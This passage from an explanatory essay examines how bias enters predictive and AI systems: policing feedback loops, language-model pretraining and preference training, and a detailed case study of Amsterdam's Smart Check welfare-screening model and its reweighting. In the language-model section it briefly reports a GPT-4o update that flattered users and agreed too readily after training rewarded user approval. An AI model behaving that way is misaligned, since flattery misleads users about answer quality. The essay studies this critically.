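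The police could also divide each district's recorded offences by its number of patrols. In the first month, both districts have five offences per patrol, which shows that they are alike. This works only while both districts have some patrols, which is a good reason to keep some where a model predicts little crime.

In other feedback loops, acting on a prediction prevents the predicted outcome. A university may predict that a student will drop out, give her extra help and see her graduate. The prediction then looks wrong because the help worked, and a model retrained on her record may learn that students like her don't need help. Another problem, mentioned by Fazelpour and Danks, is that offering support only below a certain grade gives students a reason to do worse.

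### Language models

Faults in language models are harder to trace because the models go through several rounds of training. In the first round, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger note that this text over-represents some languages and cultures, and that training a model to predict words rewards what people commonly write over what is accurate. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

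In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itay Itzhak and colleagues separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They took two models with different pretraining, finetuned each separately on two different sets of instructions, and measured more than 30 cognitive biases. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their instructions. This is good evidence that pretraining accounts for much of the pattern in a model's biases, at least for cognitive biases in fairly small models.

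Pretraining also affects later rounds of training. In preference training, developers often use a second model, the reward model, to score answers in place of people, and they usually build it from a pretrained language model. Christian and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about personal achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about warmth toward others. The difference remained when both had learned from the same human preferences.

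Preference training can also add faults. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had begun to reward answers that got a thumbs-up from users, which had probably weakened other signals that limited flattery. This reward treated users' approval as a measure of answer quality. Testing also missed the fault, because none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

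Preference training may also hide a fault without removing it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models made racist associations with text in African American dialect, although the text never mentioned race. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but left these associations in place. A developer who tested only with questions that name a group would have concluded that the training had worked. The models in that study are now old, but such a test would miss the same fault in a newer model.

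Deployment can then change a finished model's behaviour without any retraining, as the careers page did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments. The developer can't test every page that employers might paste in, so employers have to check their own. They can't redo the pretraining, but they can change what they paste in.

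## Judging a case that shows several faults at once

Tracing a fault to the stage where it arose often reveals others. A system can be wrong about people, treat them unfairly and make bad decisions at the same time, and fixing one of these faults may leave the others in place or make them worse.

### One fault without the others

Each of the three grounds of complaint can apply alone. Suppose a museum's system dates old photographs by the type of paper, and it dates those from one region ten years too early because printers there kept using an old paper after everyone else had stopped. The dates are wrong, but the errors don't help or harm anyone, and judging age by paper is a sound method.

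An example of unfairness alone would be a city that uses a system to forecast how much snow will fall on each street and publishes a rule that ploughs clear the richest districts first. The forecasts are correct and the city follows its rule exactly, but people in poorer districts wait longer for no good reason.

A process fault can also occur by itself. A chatbot that always picks the first option will answer "the Nile" when asked "Which is longer, the Nile or the Thames?" The answer is true and hurts nobody, but the chatbot chose it because of the order of the names, which is not evidence of which river is longer.

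### Why naming each fault changes the remedy

An asymmetry is often problematic on more than one ground. The food charity in *AI biases as asymmetries*, which put applications from some districts last, broke its own rule of ranking by need and then by distance. Waters and Honenberger add that it may have broken a principle of responding equally to everyone who applies. If breaking its rule were the only fault, the charity could fix the problem by announcing a new rule that ranks those districts last. But this would still be unfair, because families there would wait longer than others in equal need.

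Their other example is the model of consumer preferences that learned from an unrepresentative sample of women and so worked less well for them than for men. The developer could close that gap by discarding good data about men until the model was equally bad for both. A better sample of women would address both the error and the inequality.

The distinction between the two grounds is worth keeping even though so many cases fall under both. Waters and Honenberger compare it to the distinction between legal rights and human rights. One act can violate both, but we need to know which rights it violated before we can decide how to restore them. The comparison is a good one because a parliament can end the breach of a legal right by repealing the law, much as the charity can rewrite its rule, but neither change helps someone whose complaint never depended on the law or the rule.

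The grounds can also conflict, so that reducing one fault increases another. Amsterdam faced both overlap and conflict when it tried to build a fair system for checking welfare applications.

### What Amsterdam tried

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents investigative reporting by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks doubtful enough to send to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

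In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city had good reason to be careful, because that year the Dutch learned that their national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the scandal led the government to resign in 2021.

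Amsterdam wanted to run fewer investigations and have a larger share of them find something. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city cared less about catching as many fraudsters as possible than about keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay back the excess. City staff projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

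Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier welfare claims and number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, along with likely proxies such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model that let staff see which facts raised a score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

### Which gap to close

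A screening system has to treat applications differently, so the city had to decide what should stay the same across groups. It chose the number of people the model wrongly flags, as a share of everyone in the group. A flag is wrong if human reviewers thought the application needed no investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the original model.

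| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. The city thought the last measure was more about efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

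That is a reasonable aim, but the city's measure divides wrong flags by the whole group, including people whose applications did need investigating. On these figures, about 53 in every 100 Dutch applicants and 40 in every 100 non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the city had reduced wrong flags to 13.7 per 100 applicants in both groups, it would still have flagged 34 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26 per cent of such Dutch applicants. Someone who has filled in the form correctly cares about those percentages, but the city's measure would have shown no gap.

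### Was the model wrong about people?

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it used an official's judgement that an application deserved investigation as a proxy for the application being faulty. The city admitted that this judgement was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

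The original model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals. It does not seem to have copied this bias from the city's caseworkers, because when the city tested them, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The way caseworkers picked cases could explain the reversal. Suppose they send 100 Dutch applicants to the investigators on slight suspicion, and 40 turn out to have made serious mistakes. They send only 50 non-Dutch applicants, on stronger suspicion, and 30 turn out to have made serious mistakes. A model that learns from these cases will associate traits common among non-Dutch applicants with higher risk (60 per cent against 40), even if the two groups are equally careful overall. This is only a possibility, but if it is right, the model's unfairness to non-Dutch applicants came from an error, and correcting the error would also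 have reduced the unfairness.

### What reweighting does

The city's remedy was to reweight the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe the standard method. Each record gets the weight

(share of records in its group × share of records with its label) / share of records with both.

Suppose the data hold 500 applicants with a Western nationality and 500 with a non-Western one, and officials marked 200 of the Western applicants and 300 of the non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If nationality and label were unrelated, 250 in each group would be marked. So each marked Western case gets a weight of 250/200 = 1.25, and each marked non-Western case gets 250/300, or about 0.83. For unmarked cases the weights are swapped, with about 0.83 for Western cases and 1.25 for non-Western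 ones. In the weighted data, half of each group is marked as worth investigating.

This is a sensible correction if the original difference came from prejudice or from the way caseworkers picked cases. If the difference is real, reweighting hides it. Ionescu and colleagues simulated medical data in which the records were accurate and a minority group had an illness more often than the majority. Reweighting made the model miss an extra 6 per cent of the minority's cases, about 82 more missed patients per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from the model doing worse for the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the extra missed cases.

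A missed case in medicine leaves a patient untreated, while in Amsterdam it means that someone avoids an investigation but may have to repay money later. So if non-Western applicants really had made more mistakes, reweighting could have left some of them with the debt that the city was trying to prevent.

Reweighting worked by the city's own measure. The model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and afterwards the two rates were nearly equal. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed substantially more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports overstates this when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. The impossibility result rules out equality on every measure at once, but a model can still improve on several. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time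 parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city didn't notice because it hadn't checked how the model treated parents.

### Reasons and process

The finished model's output could depend on sex or nationality only through proxies, such as the number of addresses on file, which might correlate with recent migration or with an unsettled home life. Nationality also entered through the training weights, so the method as a whole still used it even though it wasn't one of the model's inputs.

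Smart Check did better on process than many of the systems described so far, since staff could see what lay behind a score and the model itself rejected nobody. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, describes what happened after the model flagged an application. One employee checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third, from a different department, made the final decision. These checks could protect an applicant from losing benefits by mistake, but not from being investigated if the first employee agreed with a wrong flag.

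The city was less attentive to objections from the people it planned to screen. It consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The committee persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to end the whole experiment. The city went ahead. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

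### What the pilot showed

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model.

| Who or what did the screening | More likely to wrongly flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model, tested on past applications | Men (by 14 per cent), non-Dutch nationals (by about 30 per cent) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
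| Reweighted model, same test | Nearly equal by nationality, but a wider gap for full-time parents |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Women (by 22 per cent) and Dutch nationals |

The model was now unequal in the opposite direction. It also sent more people to investigators instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed a closer look.

The extra investigations probably arose because the model was trained on cases half of which were faulty, so it overestimated faults among ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off would have reduced the flags. The reversal between groups is harder to explain, and some of it may have been due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22 per cent higher, but a gap of that size would arise about one time in six even if the model treated the sexes alike. The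 same percentage gap would be stronger evidence of a real difference if the model made many more wrong flags.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

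### What critics said no correction could mend

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought that Smart Check had unfixable problems from the start, because a model reweighted to be fair to migrants as a whole might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. A rough calculation supports his view. Six yes/no traits make 64 combinations, so 1,600 applications would give an average of 25 people in each. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the people in one combination, an estimate based on 25 of them would typically be off by about 6 percentage points. No city the size of Amsterdam could check every combination this way.

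But the same is true of caseworkers, as Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out. De Zwart has another objection that doesn't depend on error rates. He thinks nobody can predict what citizens will do next, and he doubts that it is legitimate to use data on past behaviour to judge it. This is close to the demand to be judged as an individual, which a more accurate model would not meet.

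The Participation Council called the project disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent. That figure understates what the city was looking for, which included honest mistakes that could lead to debt. But it supports the council's complaint about suspicion, because a system that treats a careless form as a possible fraud puts many honest people under investigation. Amnesty International (2026) similarly argues that the way risk profiling depicts people turns "statistical, hypothetical suspects into actual suspects".

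De Zwart also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A wrong flag in that system would mean an unnecessary letter instead of an unannounced visit. Building that system would change the first decision, what to use a prediction for, which reweighting can't do.

### Leave it, disclose it, reduce it or withdraw it

*AI biases as asymmetries* lists three responses to a bad bias: eliminate it, mitigate it, or accept it as the best available. Elsewhere it adds a fourth, reporting the bias without removing it. Amsterdam gave up its system, which is not among these responses.

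The argument for leaving Smart Check alone was that caseworkers were biased too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. If the model had found more mistakes with fewer investigations, that might have outweighed some bias. It did neither, so the city got no benefit that could offset the harm.

Disclosure helped outsiders find the gap for parents. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so it ran Lighthouse's tests itself and sent back the totals. But disclosure doesn't help a woman who has to hand over her bank statements needlessly, and what a city discloses can be out of date. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at judging which applications need investigating.

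De Koning and others on the team wanted to reduce the bias, and he suggested another 12 months of testing. They could have raised the cut-off and checked the results for parents. Chen accepts that finding a solution takes trial and error, and says "You have to pay that cost." But the applicants would have borne much of it. The city already had a safer method. In its 2022 test, investigators re-examined flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants, and the city could have kept testing this way without a live pilot.

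The pilot's results best supported withdrawing the model, but that returned applicants to the caseworkers. Women did worse than men under the caseworkers as well as in the pilot, so withdrawing the model did not resolve their complaint. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, which seems the weakest part of its response. It was right to stop using a model that brought no benefit, but it had as much reason to correct the bias it had measured in its own staff.

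Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling is inherently discriminatory, and Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports that the organisation wants it banned in areas such as policing, migration and welfare. On this view, Amsterdam should have withdrawn Smart Check even if the pilot had gone well. But a caseworker who follows a hunch also selects people by risk, so a consistent opponent of profiling would have to check everyone or choose at random.

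Random checks would give every careful applicant the same chance of a needless investigation, but they would find fewer mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications contain serious mistakes and the city can investigate 70. Random checks would find about 7 of the 100 and needlessly investigate 63 people. Caseworkers who were right about 30 of their 70 choices would needlessly investigate 40. People can reasonably disagree about whether equal risk justifies 23 more needless investigations, and someone who thinks profiling is wrong in itself may think it does.

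### If even the worst-off gain

Waters and Honenberger suggest that an unfair system may be tolerable if even the worst-off gain and no fairer system is feasible. They refer to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities can be just if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off.

Suppose caseworkers needlessly investigate 10 in 100 women and 8 in 100 men, and a new model would reduce those numbers to 7 and 3. The gap would double from 2 to 4, but women would be better off. Rejecting the model for the sake of equality seems a poor way to protect women, because three more in every 100 would be needlessly investigated.

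However, the women the model wrongly flags may not be the ones caseworkers would have wrongly flagged. Some of the 7 might be mothers with several past addresses whom a caseworker would have left alone. The change makes them worse off, and the gain to women in general does little to justify that to them. One could apply the test to smaller groups, such as these mothers, but the smaller the group, the harder it is to measure whether its members gain.

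The word "feasible" is also so loose that a city can stop paying for improvements and always say that no fairer system is available. Rawls put equal basic liberties ahead of material gains, so his principle gives little support to a system that harms people mainly by intruding into their homes and bank accounts. Smart Check would have failed the test anyway, since it led to more investigations without getting better at finding mistakes.

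### Does the threefold division hold up?

Waters and Honenberger's 2024 preprint of *AI biases as asymmetries* sorts asymmetries by which symmetry they break: between a model and its target, between groups or data points, or between how a system works and how it ideally would. The 2025 journal version sorts them by the reasons for objecting to them. In the preprint's scheme, Smart Check's gap between women and men is an "inequality bias" whether or not it is objectionable. In the journal's scheme, the gap is objectionable only if someone shows that it is inaccurate, unfair or the result of a bad process. The later scheme is more useful for judging a case, but classifying the case takes more than a count of wrong flags.

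The journal version also defines the third reason inconsistently. It starts with the violation of a process ideal, broadens this to any harm to "other desirable features" of the system, such as its efficiency or the public's trust in it, and returns to process ideals in the conclusion. On the broad reading, the €500,000 and the Participation Council's distrust would count directly against Smart Check. But then the three reasons amount to inaccuracy, unfairness and anything else, which makes the list complete almost by definition. Loss of trust is also a doubtful reason, because people can distrust a system that gives fair but unwelcome results. The narrow reading, which covers only process ideals, is better, and a city can still weigh expense and lost trust separately.

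Another worry is that inequality underlies all three categories. Waters and Honenberger concede that "inequality bias" technically covers every bias, since any asymmetry is an inequality. They reply that only some inequalities are unfair, and that their second reason covers only those. This answers the objection. The museum's system treats photographs from one region unequally, but nobody would call that unfair. However, the second category is only as clear as one's account of fairness, which the scheme doesn't supply.

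Amsterdam once had a policy that was objectionable but not asymmetric, like the benefits office that gives nobody reasons. Until 2007, the city visited the home of every applicant, and all of them had grounds to object to the intrusion. Waters and Honenberger can reply that they set out to sort asymmetries, not every wrong an institution can commit. That answers the objection, but it means their scheme doesn't cover wrongs done to everyone alike.

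The scheme also doesn't weigh one fault against another. Reweighting helped non-Western applicants but made things relatively worse for parents, and the city can't use the three categories to decide which matters more. Waters and Honenberger offer the categories only as a guide, which is fair, since it is hard to see how any formula could settle such a trade-off for every city. They also hope to block the excuse that bias is inevitable and often good. The scheme does this, because a developer who points out that every system has some asymmetry still has to defend this one against each of the three complaints.

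They go further and write that one can separate acceptable from unacceptable biases "for clear and convincing reasons". That is true of the photographs and the snowploughs. But in Amsterdam, de Koning and de Zwart disagreed even though both knew how the model worked and what the pilot had found. De Koning wanted another year to improve the model, while de Zwart thought the city should never have tried it on real people.
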